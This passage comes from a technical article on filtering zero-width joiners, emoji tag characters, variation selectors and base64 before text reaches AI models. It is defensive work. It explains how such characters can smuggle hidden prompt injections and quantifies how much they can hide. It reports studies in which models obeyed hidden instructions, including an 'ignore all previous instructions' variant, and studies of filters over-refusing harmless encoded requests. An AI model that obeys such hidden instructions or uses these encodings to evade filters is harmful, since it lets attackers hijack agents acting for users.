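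In the Persian word for "a letter", the ZWNJ stands between heh (U+0647) and alef (U+0627). Heh connects on both sides, and alef connects to the letter before it, so rule A1 allows the ZWNJ. The rule forbids it two places earlier, between the first alef and meem (U+0645), because alef never connects to the letter after it and there is no connection to break. A joiner between two Latin letters fails all three rules, because Latin letters don't connect in this sense and have no virama.

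The other two examples also pass. The Malayalam word has a letter, a virama, the ZWNJ and another letter, as A2 requires. The Sinhala name satisfies B because it has a letter, a virama and the ZWJ, followed by a consonant.

These rules are for identifiers, so a filter for free text needs exceptions. Davis and Suignard deliberately leave out teaching material that shows the joining forms of letters in isolation, so the rules would flag an Arabic lesson. They would also flag the many emoji that contain a ZWJ but no virama. Bengali writes "rally" as র‍্যালি, with the ZWJ before the virama, which rule B doesn't cover. Davis and Suignard list this order among the extra patterns a more advanced implementation can allow.

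The rules also apply only to the joiner. T includes most other invisible characters, such as tag characters, so a filter has to check for those separately.

A joiner that fails the rules may be harmless. A Persian writer may type a ZWNJ before a plural ending out of habit, even after a letter that doesn't connect to the next one. Deleting that ZWNJ doesn't change how the word looks, whereas rejecting the message would be a false block.

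### The rules for domain names

Domain names have similar rules, called CONTEXTJ, in the internet standard RFC 5892. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012) reproduces the one for ZWNJ. The result is "True" if a virama comes immediately before the ZWNJ or the surrounding letters fit the same pattern as in A1, and "False" otherwise. A draft in the mailing-list message *CONTEXTJ Rules* gives Persian spelling and the display of consonant clusters in Indic scripts as the reasons.

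The virama case in CONTEXTJ is looser than A2 because it doesn't require a letter after the ZWNJ. A ZWNJ that follows a virama at the end of a name therefore passes CONTEXTJ but fails A2.

Josefsson (2011), in *U+200C rule*, asked what software should do with a name that contains two ZWNJs, only one of them in a permitted position. An ordinary pattern search would find the permitted one and accept the whole name, so the software has to test each joiner separately. Otherwise, one correctly spelled Persian word in an email could lead a filter to accept every joiner in the message.

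According to *Proposal for an option in UAX #31 to prohibit ZWJ/ZWNJ* (Freytag and Suignard, 2022), the root zone of the domain name system, which holds endings such as .com, bans both joiners. The reference rules for names one level below allow them only in listed sequences, such as particular Sinhala clusters.

A list of sequences would also suit Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one case. Tamil words contain many viramas, so A2 and B permit many sequences with joiners, most of them visually confusable with the same text without the joiner. Davis and Suignard suggest that software can allow the one necessary sequence and forbid the rest.

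### Unicode's change of default

Until 2022, the Unicode security profile for identifiers listed both joiners among its exceptionally allowed characters. Unicode 15.0 restricted them by default. Software that follows the profile but still allows them must declare the change and either apply A1, A2 and B or document any other contexts where it permits them.

Leroy and Davis (2022) explain in *Status report of the source code working group for UTC #171* that the change grew out of Freytag and Suignard's proposal. Freytag and Suignard reported a widely held view that the few words that need joiners don't outweigh the security risk of characters that people can't reliably detect. They also argued that an identifier only has to be a "useful mnemonic" and doesn't have to reproduce every word of a language faithfully.

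Six months later, Leroy and Davis (2022) argued in *Proposed changes to Unicode properties and reports for source code handling* that the default identifier syntax, which determines what counts as a name, should include joiners. That syntax already allowed 256 variation selectors, which are also invisible and mostly have no visible effect. Singling out the joiners gave the false impression that other identifiers had no invisible characters. It also led the designers of Rust and Python to exclude the joiners, which some languages need, while allowing the variation selectors.

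Unicode 15.1 made this change. *Unicode Identifiers and Syntax* (Davis and Leroy, 2025) includes joiners in the default syntax, although the security profile still excludes them. It also advises removing joiners from general-purpose identifiers unless a particular use requires them. In *UAX Profiles*, Leroy (2024) defended the default to a C++ developer, arguing that modern languages such as Persian need joiners and that allowing them hardly changes the security risk.

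A compiler can have a permissive syntax because it can add warnings, as Rust's does for characters that the security profile restricts. A site can display the joiner in user names but ignore it when comparing them. The Persian spellings of "names" and "a letter" would then count as the same user name, which is a small loss. In a bug report or an email, merging the two words would change what the writer said, and the argument about mnemonics doesn't apply.

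### What GitHub's filter does to the Persian word

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. GitHub's MCP server lets models read and act on material stored on GitHub. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now removes invisible characters from issues (bug reports) and pull requests (proposed code changes) before passing the text to a model.

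Glama, a directory of MCP servers, has a copy of the code. The filter checks the text one character at a time and deletes any on a fixed list. The list includes U+200C, the direction marks U+200E and U+200F, most other bidi controls, and tag characters. It does not include U+200D, perhaps because many emoji need it.

The table compares this list with a filter that deletes joiners only where A1, A2 and B forbid them. The results come from applying the code and the rules by hand, not from reported incidents.

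| Text in an issue | Model receives, with GitHub's list | Model receives, with A1, A2 and B |
|---|---|---|
| Persian "a letter" | The spelling of "names" | "a letter" |
| Malayalam "eyewitness" | A misspelling | Correct spelling |
| Sinhala "Sri Lanka" | Correct spelling | Correct spelling |
| "delete" with a ZWNJ inside | "delete" | "delete" |
| "delete" with a ZWJ inside | "delete" with the ZWJ still inside | "delete" |

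The fixed list does worse on these examples because it damages two legitimate words and leaves an invisible character in the middle of an English one.

A language model will often infer the intended Persian word from the rest of the sentence, but a short issue title provides less context. If an agent rewrites the issue's description, it may save the damaged spelling where other people will see it. Deleting the direction marks affects the model less, because it receives the words in their stored order anyway.

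The server's own tests, also on Glama, contain no Persian or Indic text. Five of the sample texts include a ZWNJ, for example between "Hello" and "World" or at the end of a line. Rules A1 and A2 would delete the ZWNJ in all five, so a context rule would give the same results on these samples. One other test would have to change because it checks whether U+200C should be removed without supplying any surrounding text. The code that makes this decision receives a single character, so it can't check the characters on either side.

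The steps would have to stay in the same order. In a fuller copy of the code, the server removes invisible characters before it looks for hidden text in code blocks and filters HTML. One of the tests puts invisible spaces between the three backticks that open a code block, and the code-block check recognises the block only after those spaces are removed.

Other software deletes both joiners. *Output Sanitization* describes an MCP server from the security company Zscaler that removes ZWJ and ZWNJ from every string a tool returns, so the Sinhala name would lose its joiner too. WordPress began removing zero-width characters from web addresses in 2021 to keep their long encoded forms out of links (johnjamesjacoby, 2021, *Changeset 51984*). A later bug report, *Automatic removal of "Zero-width non-joiner" in URL* (2022), rates the loss of ZWNJ "critical".

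Speed is a weak reason to ban joiners. Davis and Suignard point out that joiners are rare in identifiers, so software seldom has to run the full test. Persian prose has more of them, but the filter still only needs to examine the characters around each one.

As with look-alike letters, the filter can search a separate copy of the text. It removes all joiners from that copy, but only the misplaced ones from the version it passes on. The filter can then also find search terms in Persian words, which an attacker could split with a ZWNJ that A1 permits.

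### How much a permitted joiner can hide

A context rule leaves some room for a hidden message, because a writer can add or omit a joiner wherever the rule permits one. With one kind of joiner, each eligible position can carry at most one bit.

The Persian sentence او نامه‌ای نوشت ("She wrote a letter") has 14 characters without its ZWNJ, including two spaces. Five pairs of neighbouring letters would normally connect, three in the second word and two in the third, so A1 allows a ZWNJ in five places.

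| Rule for joiners | Possible versions of the sentence | Most it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 1 | 0 bits |
| ZWNJ where A1 allows it, at most one per sentence | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| ZWNJ where A1 allows it | 2⁵ = 32 | 5 bits |
| One joiner of either kind in any of the 13 gaps between characters | 3¹³ | About 21 bits |
| Any number, anywhere | No limit | No limit |

An English letter normally takes 8 bits, so under A1 the sentence can't hide even one letter. With unrestricted joiners, an attacker could encode the 16 characters of "delete the inbox" by putting 128 joiners after a single character, using one kind for 0 and the other for 1. Under A1 the same instruction would need 26 sentences like this one. Persian readers would probably notice the extra ZWNJs, because each one visibly separates letters that should connect. The model would also have to decode the pattern, so these figures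 are upper limits on what could get through.

Indic scripts have a little more room for hidden data because, after some viramas, a writer can choose between ZWNJ, ZWJ and no joiner, which gives about 1.6 bits per position. In Tamil, most of these choices would also be invisible.

A limit on frequency reduces the capacity further. If a text has n eligible positions and the filter allows at most k joiners, the hidden message can contain at most

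log₂ [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] bits

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. For a document with 1,000 eligible positions, a limit of 50 joiners cuts the maximum from 1,000 bits to about 282. That is still enough for 35 English letters, so the limit helps most with short messages.

The limit on joiners has to come from real Persian text and count joiners against the positions where they are allowed. Ordinary English normally has no joiners outside emoji, so a limit based on English messages would block customers who write correctly spelled Persian.

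## Flag emoji and the tag characters inside them

The joiner rules for Persian and Indic words don't cover emoji, so a filter for free text needs a separate rule for emoji. Besides joiners, emoji use variation selectors and tag characters, which are also invisible.

### How software builds an emoji

Many emoji are single code points, but others are sequences of code points that software draws as one picture. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2025) defines the main kinds.

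| Emoji | Code points | Construction |
|---|---|---|
| Grinning face | U+1F600 | One code point |
| Flag of Canada | U+1F1E8 U+1F1E6 | Two special letters, C and A |
| Family of two adults and a child | U+1F9D1 U+200D U+1F9D1 U+200D U+1F9D2 | Three people with joiners between them |
| Red heart | U+2764 U+FE0F | A heart symbol and a variation selector |
| Flag of Wales | U+1F3F4 and six tag characters | A black flag and a region code |

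If a phone has no picture for a joined sequence, it ignores the joiners and shows the parts side by side. A filter that deletes joiners has the same effect, so a three-person family emoji appears as three separate people.

The variation selector U+FE0F specifies the colourful picture form of a character, and U+FE0E specifies the plain text form, which takes the colour of the surrounding words. One emoji can need several invisible characters. The male detective, for example, consists of two visible symbols, two selectors and a joiner (U+1F575 U+FE0F U+200D U+2642 U+FE0F).

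The flag of Wales has more invisible characters than visible ones.

| Code point | Meaning |
|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | Black flag |
| U+E0067 | g |
| U+E0062 | b |
| U+E0077 | w |
| U+E006C | l |
| U+E0073 | s |
| U+E007F | End of the code |

Each tag character's code point is an ordinary character's code point plus E0000 in hexadecimal, so U+E0067 corresponds to g, which is U+0067. The tag letters in the Welsh flag spell gbwls, where gb is Great Britain and wls is Wales. In the flags of England and Scotland, the last three letters are eng and sct.

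Software that doesn't support tag sequences draws only the black flag, and a filter that deletes the tag characters leaves only the black flag in the text. If a message labels the two numbers in a rugby score with the English and Welsh flags, the filtered text that reaches the model no longer shows who won.

### Why a grammar isn't enough

A filter that accepts any tag sequence following Unicode's grammar could let hidden instructions through. The grammar requires only an emoji, at least one tag character and the closing character. A separate rule limits the whole sequence to 32 code points, which leaves room for 30 hidden characters, more than the 16 in "Delete the inbox".

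The Unicode Consortium also publishes a shorter pattern for finding possible emoji quickly. That pattern has no length limit because later checks are meant to remove false matches. A filter that used it alone would accept a smiley followed by an entire hidden email.

A valid flag must meet stricter conditions. It must start with the black flag emoji, its code may contain only digits and lowercase letters, and the code must belong to a real region in Unicode's database. In the table, lowercase letters stand for tag characters.

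| Sequence | Status |
|---|---|
| Black flag, gbwls, end | Valid and recommended (Wales) |
| Black flag, usca, end | Valid but not recommended (California) |
| Black flag, uksct, end | Invalid, because the region code for the UK is gb |
| Man, usca, end | Invalid, because the first emoji isn't a black flag |
| Black flag, usca | Ill-formed, because the closing character is missing |

"Recommended" is short for "recommended for general interchange", the Unicode Consortium's label for emoji that it intends many platforms to support. The Consortium lists them in downloadable data files. Emojipedia's *What's New In Unicode 17.0* (2025) gave the total as 3,953. Only three of them are tag sequences, for England, Scotland and Wales, and the Consortium recommends the same three in version 18.0.

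This finite list makes context-sensitive allowlisting practical. When the filter finds an invisible character in an emoji, it looks up the whole sequence and keeps the character if the sequence is on the list. It doesn't have to identify the language or guess what the sender meant. Only three sequences on the list contain tag characters, and each is seven code points long. Choosing among these three flags can convey at most 1.6 bits of information, and the reader can see which flag the sender chose.

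### Keeping the list current

The list changes every year. *What's New In Unicode 18.0* (Broni, 2026) reports 19 additions approved on 16 September 2026, which would bring the total to 3,972. Nine are new code points, including a pickle and a lighthouse, and ten are skin-tone versions of two thumb signs. None of the 19 contains an invisible character, so a filter that consults the list only when it finds an invisible character would have accepted them all, even with the previous year's file. A filter that checks every emoji against that file would have blocked new emoji such as the pickle.

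Other versions have added joined sequences, so the filter still needs regular updates. Developers should wait for the final files, because previews can change. According to Broni, the 18.0 preview included a face with squinting eyes, which the Unicode Consortium later replaced with a cracking face. The Consortium's *Emoji Recently Added, v18.0* tells developers to use the data files because its charts may change at any time.

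Some legitimate emoji aren't on the recommended list. Emojipedia's *Emoji Tag Sequence* notes that, as of 2020, WhatsApp supported a flag of Texas that the Consortium didn't recommend. Some emoji showing groups of people with different skin tones are also valid but not recommended. A messaging service with many Texan customers could add their flag as an exception, which would give its filter one more string to check.

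Older programs sometimes omit a variation selector from an emoji. The Unicode Consortium's test file lists these shorter forms alongside the full ones, so a developer can load both and avoid blocking text from old phones.

### Microsoft's signature and the flags of Britain

Microsoft's experience shows how much the three exceptions matter. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a signature, or search rule, that the company wrote to find hidden prompt injections in email. "ASCII smuggling" is a common name for hiding text in tag characters and other invisible characters.

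The first version of the signature flagged every character from U+E0000 to U+E007F. It kept flagging a small number of legitimate messages. The researchers found that every one contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales, so they changed the signature to exclude those flags.

The remaining hits were mostly harmless too. They came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and security or AI researchers who were forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. Blocking them would have interrupted legitimate work, but they were useful as a baseline because a sudden rise would suggest an attack.

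Microsoft counted more than 1.3 million hits on Monday, 9 February 2026, up from roughly 21,000 the day before. The post is inconsistent about the earlier level, since a chart caption puts the baseline in the low thousands through 8 February. But the caption also calls the jump about a hundredfold, which fits 21,000 better.

| Date in 2026 | Messages that matched |
|---|---|
| 8 February | About 21,000 |
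| 9 February | More than 1.3 million |
| 11 February | More than 2.3 million |
| 26 February | 2.37 million, the peak |
| Late March | About 80% fewer per weekday than in the first phase |
| After 15 May | A sharp drop, then low numbers with occasional small spikes |

The messages were phishing emails offering business loans and credit, and they contained no instructions for an AI system. The sender had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", which split the word for a filter while readers still saw it whole. Spammers had used HTML comments the same way more than twenty years earlier.

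The emails came from hundreds of disposable domains with names made from words like "capital", "boost" and "harbor". The sender used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service, which made the messages harder to block based on the sending server's reputation. Volume fell to almost nothing every weekend and recovered on Monday, a pattern Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk sending.

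About 96% of the messages that the signature flagged came from the campaign. Blocking every match would be better than delivering them all if losing one legitimate message did less harm than delivering 24 phishing emails. But Microsoft flagged over 99% of the phishing messages through layers that didn't depend on the tag characters, such as sender and link reputation, authentication checks and machine-learning classifiers.

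That figure comes from the company that sells the product, and it doesn't show how well a simpler filter would have worked. Even 1% of the peak day's messages would be about 24,000 emails. Still, the figure suggests that Microsoft had little need to block emails just because they contained tag characters.

The signature also appeared in only one phase of the campaign. The security company Fortra had documented the operation before it began using tag characters, and the operation continued after it stopped using them. A defender who judged the threat by the number of tag characters would have concluded in late May that the sender had nearly given up.

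### Count the characters before deleting them

Deleting stray tag characters rejoins the words they split and removes any hidden instructions. But a stray tag character is strong evidence that something is wrong, and a filter that silently deletes it loses that evidence.

Microsoft recommends that filters remove or normalise tag characters before looking for suspicious words, and treat tag characters outside known flags as a strong sign of an anomaly. It also recommends the same cleaning for email that an AI assistant will read. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation reached the same verdicts with and without the invisible characters, and that it treated heavy use of them as suspicious.

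The order of the steps matters:

1. Find the three recommended flags and leave them intact.
2. Record the number and positions of all other tag characters.
3. Delete those characters.
4. Search the cleaned text for suspicious words or instructions.
5. Add the recorded evidence to the message's score.

The exception in step 1 has to apply only to the seven code points of a flag. Otherwise a Welsh flag in the signature line would exempt the whole message.

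A filter can flag a message without blocking it. The assistant could summarise the cleaned email but ask its user before sending a reply or deleting anything. A security researcher who forwards a sample would lose only a few seconds. If the filter only removed the hidden characters, the assistant would treat the rest of the message as ordinary mail, even though the sender had tried to hide something in it.

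The Unicode Consortium also recommends that software supporting tag sequences mark invalid ones with a "missing emoji" symbol. Not all software supports tag sequences, so filter designers can't rely on the recipient to notice an invalid one.

### Do models follow invisible instructions?

A model can recognise hidden text without obeying it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often five models obeyed it. The test reverses a normal CAPTCHA, which people can pass and machines can't, by giving the model characters that a person can't see.

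Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each one to reply with a particular wrong answer. If the model gave only that answer, it had followed the instruction. Graves hid the instructions in two ways, with tag characters and with zero-width characters, and included a control version of each question with nothing hidden.

The experiment also varied how much help the model received. In the first condition, it received no hint. In the second, the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, named the invisible characters, and in the third it explained exactly how to decode them. The fourth added a more hostile instruction to this explanation, telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. Graves ran every condition with and without a tool that let the model execute Python code, and collected 8,308 answers in total.

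The table gives the share of answers that followed the hidden instruction, averaged over both ways of hiding it and all four levels of help.

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

With the tool, a model could write a short program to decode the characters instead of working them out from its input. But these averages overstate the danger of an ordinary email, because in most conditions the model was told that hidden text was present. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rates were between 0% and 11%. Some combinations reached 98% to 100%, but only when the model had both the hint and the tool.

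Someone who only sends an email can't normally edit the system prompt, but Graves points out that an attacker who supplies part of the prompt, such as a tool description, could add the hint there. The results therefore matter more for an agent that runs code and loads tools from strangers than for a program that only summarises mail. Even so, 11% would be far too high for an agent that reads thousands of web pages.

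The models also differed in which characters they could decode. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the instructions hidden in zero-width characters but almost none of those hidden in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the tag-character instructions and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. A filter that handled only tag characters would not have removed most of the danger for either model.

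Hostile wording made Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to obey, perhaps because they had been trained to resist such phrases, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to obey. Models scored only 62% to 90% on the control questions, partly because the automatic grader failed to recognise some long-winded correct answers. It may have missed some obedient answers in the same way.

Newer models have replaced all five, and the study tested only hidden instructions to give a wrong trivia answer. So it is better evidence about what makes the attack work than about how often it would succeed today.

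Graves recommends removing tag characters and suspicious runs of zero-width characters before text reaches a model, but not every zero-width character, because Indic text and joined emoji need some of them. Removing tag characters requires an exception for flag emoji, like the one Microsoft made. Graves also suggests flagging code that decodes Unicode characters. This would catch a model decoding a hidden order, but also a programmer asking an assistant why a file won't compile, so it works better as evidence than as a reason to stop the program.

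### Variation selectors in emoji and surnames

Variation selectors are harder to allowlist than tag characters because they have uses beyond emoji. They also pose a risk. Graves cites work by Gao and colleagues in which variation selectors changed how a model's tokeniser split a prompt, without visibly changing the prompt, and helped it get past the model's safety training.

Unicode has 256 of these selectors. The two for emoji belong to a group of 16, some of which choose between forms of mathematical symbols and other characters. The other 240 choose between forms of Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses. These differences matter most in names. Some people named Watanabe write the second character of their surname as 邉 (U+9089), which has more than a dozen registered forms with slightly different strokes. A family may accept only one form, which an invisible selector after the character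 specifies.

The emoji list doesn't cover surnames, so a filter that relied on it would delete the selector from Watanabe's name. Unicode also publishes lists of other permitted pairs of a character and a selector. The emoji pairs are in one file, other standard pairs are in another, and the forms of Chinese characters are in the Ideographic Variation Database. Using all three, the filter keeps a variation selector only if it directly follows a base character with which it forms a registered pair. It counts and deletes any other selector.

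| Text | Code points | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Red heart | U+2764 U+FE0F | Keeps the selector |
| 邉 in Watanabe | U+9089 U+E0100 | Keeps the selector |
| 邉 with two selectors | U+9089 U+E0100 U+E0101 | Keeps the first and deletes the second |
| Red heart with a selector meant for names | U+2764 U+E0100 | Deletes the selector |
| Latin a with an emoji selector | U+0061 U+FE0F | Deletes the selector |

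The rule also handles the male detective emoji, whose two selectors each follow a different base character. It accepts some old emoji that put an unnecessary selector before a skin tone. The Unicode Consortium calls these sequences defective but allows software to support them, so blocking them would be a false block.

Legitimate software can also misplace a selector. The circled capital Ⓜ forms a registered pair with U+FE0F, but the small ⓜ does not, so converting text to lower case can turn a permitted pair into a forbidden one. The filter should therefore check selectors before changing the case. Deleting the selector after ⓜ is harmless because the selector doesn't affect how the letter looks.

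Registered pairs still leave a little room for hidden data. If a character has 15 registered forms, a writer has 16 choices, including no selector. That choice can encode 4 bits, or half an English letter. A long list of Japanese names could therefore hold a short message, although a model would have to work out how to decode it. Without the rule, an attacker could attach any number of selectors to a single character.

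Deleting every variation selector would do little harm to text that a model will only summarise. The model still receives a heart, though a black-and-white one, and the name Watanabe. The context rule is worth the extra work when an agent writes text back into a customer database. If the filter has deleted the selector, the agent may save a different form of the surname from the one the customer typed.

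## Base64 and other encodings that a filter must decode before judging

Software uses base64 to send images and other binary data through systems built for text. Attackers use it because many language models can read it without a separate decoder. A filter that searches for "delete" misses the word when it is written as `ZGVsZXRl`. Rules for joiners, tag characters and look-alike letters don't catch it either, because a base64 string contains only ordinary, visible characters.

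### Three bytes become four characters

*The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) describes the standard Base64 method. The encoder takes three bytes (24 bits) at a time and splits them into four groups of six bits. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 that stands for one character in a fixed alphabet: uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits, + and /.

| Step | First half of "delete" |
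|---|---|
| Letters | d e l |
| Bytes | 01100100 01100101 01101100 |
| Groups of six bits | 011001 000110 010101 101100 |
| Numbers | 25, 6, 21, 44 |
| Base64 | Z G V s |

If one or two bytes are left over at the end, the encoder pads the output with = signs. So n bytes become 4 × ⌈n/3⌉ characters, an increase of about a third. Email limits encoded lines to 76 characters, and the line breaks bring the increase to about 37%.

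Adding `ZGVsZXRl`, the Base64 form of "delete", to the filter's search terms wouldn't help much, because Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three and the output depends on how the word lines up with those groups. With one space in front, "delete" becomes `IGRlbGV0ZQ==`.

Legitimate input often contains base64. Mail programs use it for attachments, and web pages can embed small images in their HTML this way. The certificates that prove a website's identity are usually shared as base64 between a BEGIN line and an END line. Many access tokens, which keep a user logged in, consist of base64 parts joined by dots. Programmers paste all of these into questions when something doesn't work.

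### Why "password" looks like base64

The word "password" is valid base64 because its eight characters all belong to the base64 alphabet and its length is a multiple of four. It decodes to the six bytes A5 AB 2C C2 8A DD, which are meaningless.

Some published detectors use loose tests for base64. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter that slides a four-character window along the text and checks whether the characters belong to the base64 alphabet. As described, the test would flag almost any English sentence, since "text" and "word" both qualify. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) adds a minimum length and requires the input to decode successfully. But its formula tests the input as a whole, so it would probably miss one encoded sentence in the middle of a normal email.

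Each test makes its own mistakes.

| Test | Harmless text it picks out | Encoded text it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 characters only, length a multiple of four | "password" | Many access tokens, which use - and _ and leave out the = signs |
| At least 24 characters | A 40-character Git commit identifier | "delete", which needs only eight |
| Decodes without an error | The same Git identifier | A string with a stray character, if the decoder is strict |
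| Decodes to readable text | An encoded "hello world" in a tutorial | Images, compressed files, encrypted text |
| A label declares it as base64 | A correctly labelled photo | Anything pasted without a label |

The third test depends on the decoder. Josefsson's standard requires software to reject a string that contains characters outside the alphabet, unless another standard overrides that rule. The email standard does, and requires software to ignore those characters. A strict filter in front of a lenient mail program will therefore skip strings that the mail program decodes.

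A filter can distinguish base64-encoded text from random strings well by requiring both a minimum length and readable decoded output. About 37% of all byte values are printable basic Latin characters, so a random eight-character string has about a 1 in 380 chance of decoding to six printable characters. A random 24-character string has about a 1 in 56 million chance of decoding to 18. "Delete the inbox" takes exactly 24 characters in base64, so a 24-character minimum would still catch it.

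*Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) describes software that looks for personal data in web traffic. It decodes a string only if the string fits a strict pattern and the result is mostly printable text. This rule is sensible for finding names and addresses, but a security filter that relied on it alone would ignore every image and compressed file.

A measure of randomness doesn't fill the gap. The usual one is entropy,

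H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i. H reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte when all 256 values are equally common. English prose scores a little over 4. A JPEG photo and an encrypted message both score close to 8, because compression removes the repetition that makes some bytes more common than others, and encryption disguises it. On short strings the measure can't even separate noise from prose, since 24 characters can never score above log₂ 24, or about 4.6.

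The file format is a better guide. Every PNG image starts with the same eight bytes, so its base64 always starts with `iVBORw0KGgo`. But an attacker can copy those bytes, so the filter must open the whole file as an image before accepting the label.

### Decode a copy, then inspect it

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) lists what one input scanner for AI payment agents could detect. It caught look-alike letters, zero-width characters and HTML comments as they stood, but it missed instructions in base64. The paper's remedy is to decode before scanning. A full version of that step looks like this:

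1. Find the candidates: strings with a label that declares them as base64, and unlabelled strings that pass the length and alphabet tests.
2. Decode a copy and leave the original as it is.
3. Work out the type of the result from its contents, and compare it with the declared type.
4. Inspect the result with a tool for that type, such as a text filter or an image reader.
5. If the result contains another candidate or a compressed file, repeat, up to a fixed depth and a fixed total size.
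6. Apply a separate rule to whatever is still unread.

As with look-alike letters, the filter should record where each piece of the copy came from in the original.

The depth limit has to leave room for normal mail. A zipped photo attached to a forwarded email already needs three steps: open the forwarded message, decode the attachment, and unzip it. The size limit matters mostly for compressed files, because a small one can expand about a thousandfold and use up the filter's memory. Base64 text shrinks when decoded. Ten layers make a text about 18 times longer, but the attacker has to send all of it. The filter should count bytes as they come out, stop at the limit, and mark anything it didn't get to as unread rather than harmless.

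Mail gateways handle attachments in much the same way, but they can find encoded content more easily because an email's headers specify which parts are encoded and what type each part has. The recipient's mail program decodes only those parts, so it displays an unlabelled base64 string in the body undecoded. A language model can decode that string without a header, so an AI filter has to search the body as well.

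### What the filter cannot read

Some content that a filter still cannot read after decoding is legitimate. The signature at the end of a signed access token decodes to bytes that look random, and so does an encrypted backup. Gateways also cannot read password-protected archives, which administrators can choose to block, hold for approval or deliver with a warning.

The text around an unreadable string can still indicate that the string is malicious. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a program that prepares software packages for a language model to judge. In one package, the code ran a hidden program stored as compressed base64. The decoding step skipped the string because it couldn't handle the compression. A later step cut the string short, which left the model with code that runs something hidden, and the model's malice score rose from 0.3 to 0.9. This is a single example, but across the files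 in the study, code that could run text as a program was 7.3 times more frequent in malicious files than in harmless ones.

An AI assistant may also be able to read text that its filter can't. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reports on encrypted instructions that got past the first check and became readable only when the assistant decrypted them with its own code tool. A developer can reduce this risk by filtering tool output as strictly as an untrusted web page. That doesn't help when the model decodes a string internally, because there is no decoded text for the filter to inspect. The remaining safeguard is to limit what the assistant may do after it reads something the filter couldn't.

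### False alarms on harmless encoded text

Few tests of AI filters include harmless encoded text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that attack tests encode only harmful requests, while two widely used tests of excessive refusal never mention encodings. A model that refuses everything in an odd format therefore gets an excellent score.

In one study, four small open chat models received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests on similar subjects. The models refused between 1% and 16% of the harmless requests in plain text, and between 30% and 99% when those requests were written in look-alike letters inside a prompt that announced an encoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the harmless requests when the prompt announced an encoding but the letters were unchanged. None of the four models could read base64, so the study has no usable figure for it.

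The best evidence on base64 comes from *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a filter for skill files, the documents that tell a coding agent how to do a particular job. The files were 1,500 harmless ones from public sources and 150 malicious ones written for the test. The filter first checks each file against 530 patterns for suspicious content, including base64. If any match, a language model reads up to 20 excerpts, each with 500 characters on either side of a match, and decides whether the file is malicious.

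| Filter | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files caught |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 27.1% | 90.0% |
| Patterns, then a model that reads the excerpts | 1.13% | 76.9% |

About 13 of the 17 remaining false alarms came from base64 in code examples and technical documentation. The model had the surrounding text but detected no clear sign that the strings were harmless. Only about three of the 17 were rated serious enough to block outright.

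Yang and colleagues consider the tradeoff strongly favourable because the model removed 389 false alarms and missed 20 more malicious files. That holds if one missed file does less harm than about 19 false alarms, which is doubtful when the file can steal passwords. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of files were malicious, the break-even point would be nearly 200 false alarms per missed file. They cite a report that about 20% of the skills in one public registry were malicious, and at that rate the break-even point would be about eight.

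In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested decoding inputs before inspecting them. They disguised 100 harmful requests in eleven ways, including base64, program code and text inside images. A model restated each input in plain language, and a separate AI filter judged the result. In the table, an attack counts as successful if any of the eleven versions gets through, and the refusals include those by the chat model behind the filter.

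| What the filter checks | WildGuard: attacks that succeed | WildGuard: harmless prompts refused | LlamaGuard-3: attacks that succeed | LlamaGuard-3: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 48% | 66% | 29% |
| Decoded copy | 68% | 62% | 78% | 33% |
| Decoded copy and undecoded text | 43% | 83% | 49% | 36% |

Decoding alone made LlamaGuard-3 worse. When requests were disguised as program code, it blocked 94% of them in their original form but only 21% after the model had restated them, so the restatement had removed the evidence. Checking both versions helped and also increased refusals with every filter.

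These refusal rates are far too high for any real service, but the harmless prompts came from a collection chosen to look harmful, and the chat model refused 26% of them with no filter. On text prompts, decoding reduced refusals with WildGuard from 79% to 68%. The increase came from images, whose text WildGuard couldn't read before decoding. The decoding step was a language model writing a summary, whereas an ordinary base64 decoder returns the exact original.

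*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a detector that examines a model's internal activity. With Qwen-7B, it gave no false alarms on 46 harmless scenarios, including explanations of base64 and programming tasks that used it. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, and the detector's thresholds had to be reset for two other models.

### Spotlighting, or base64 as a defence

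*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) proposes marking untrusted text so that a model can tell it from the developer's instructions. In the strongest version, the software encodes the whole document in base64, and the system prompt tells the model to decode and summarise it but not to follow any instructions inside.

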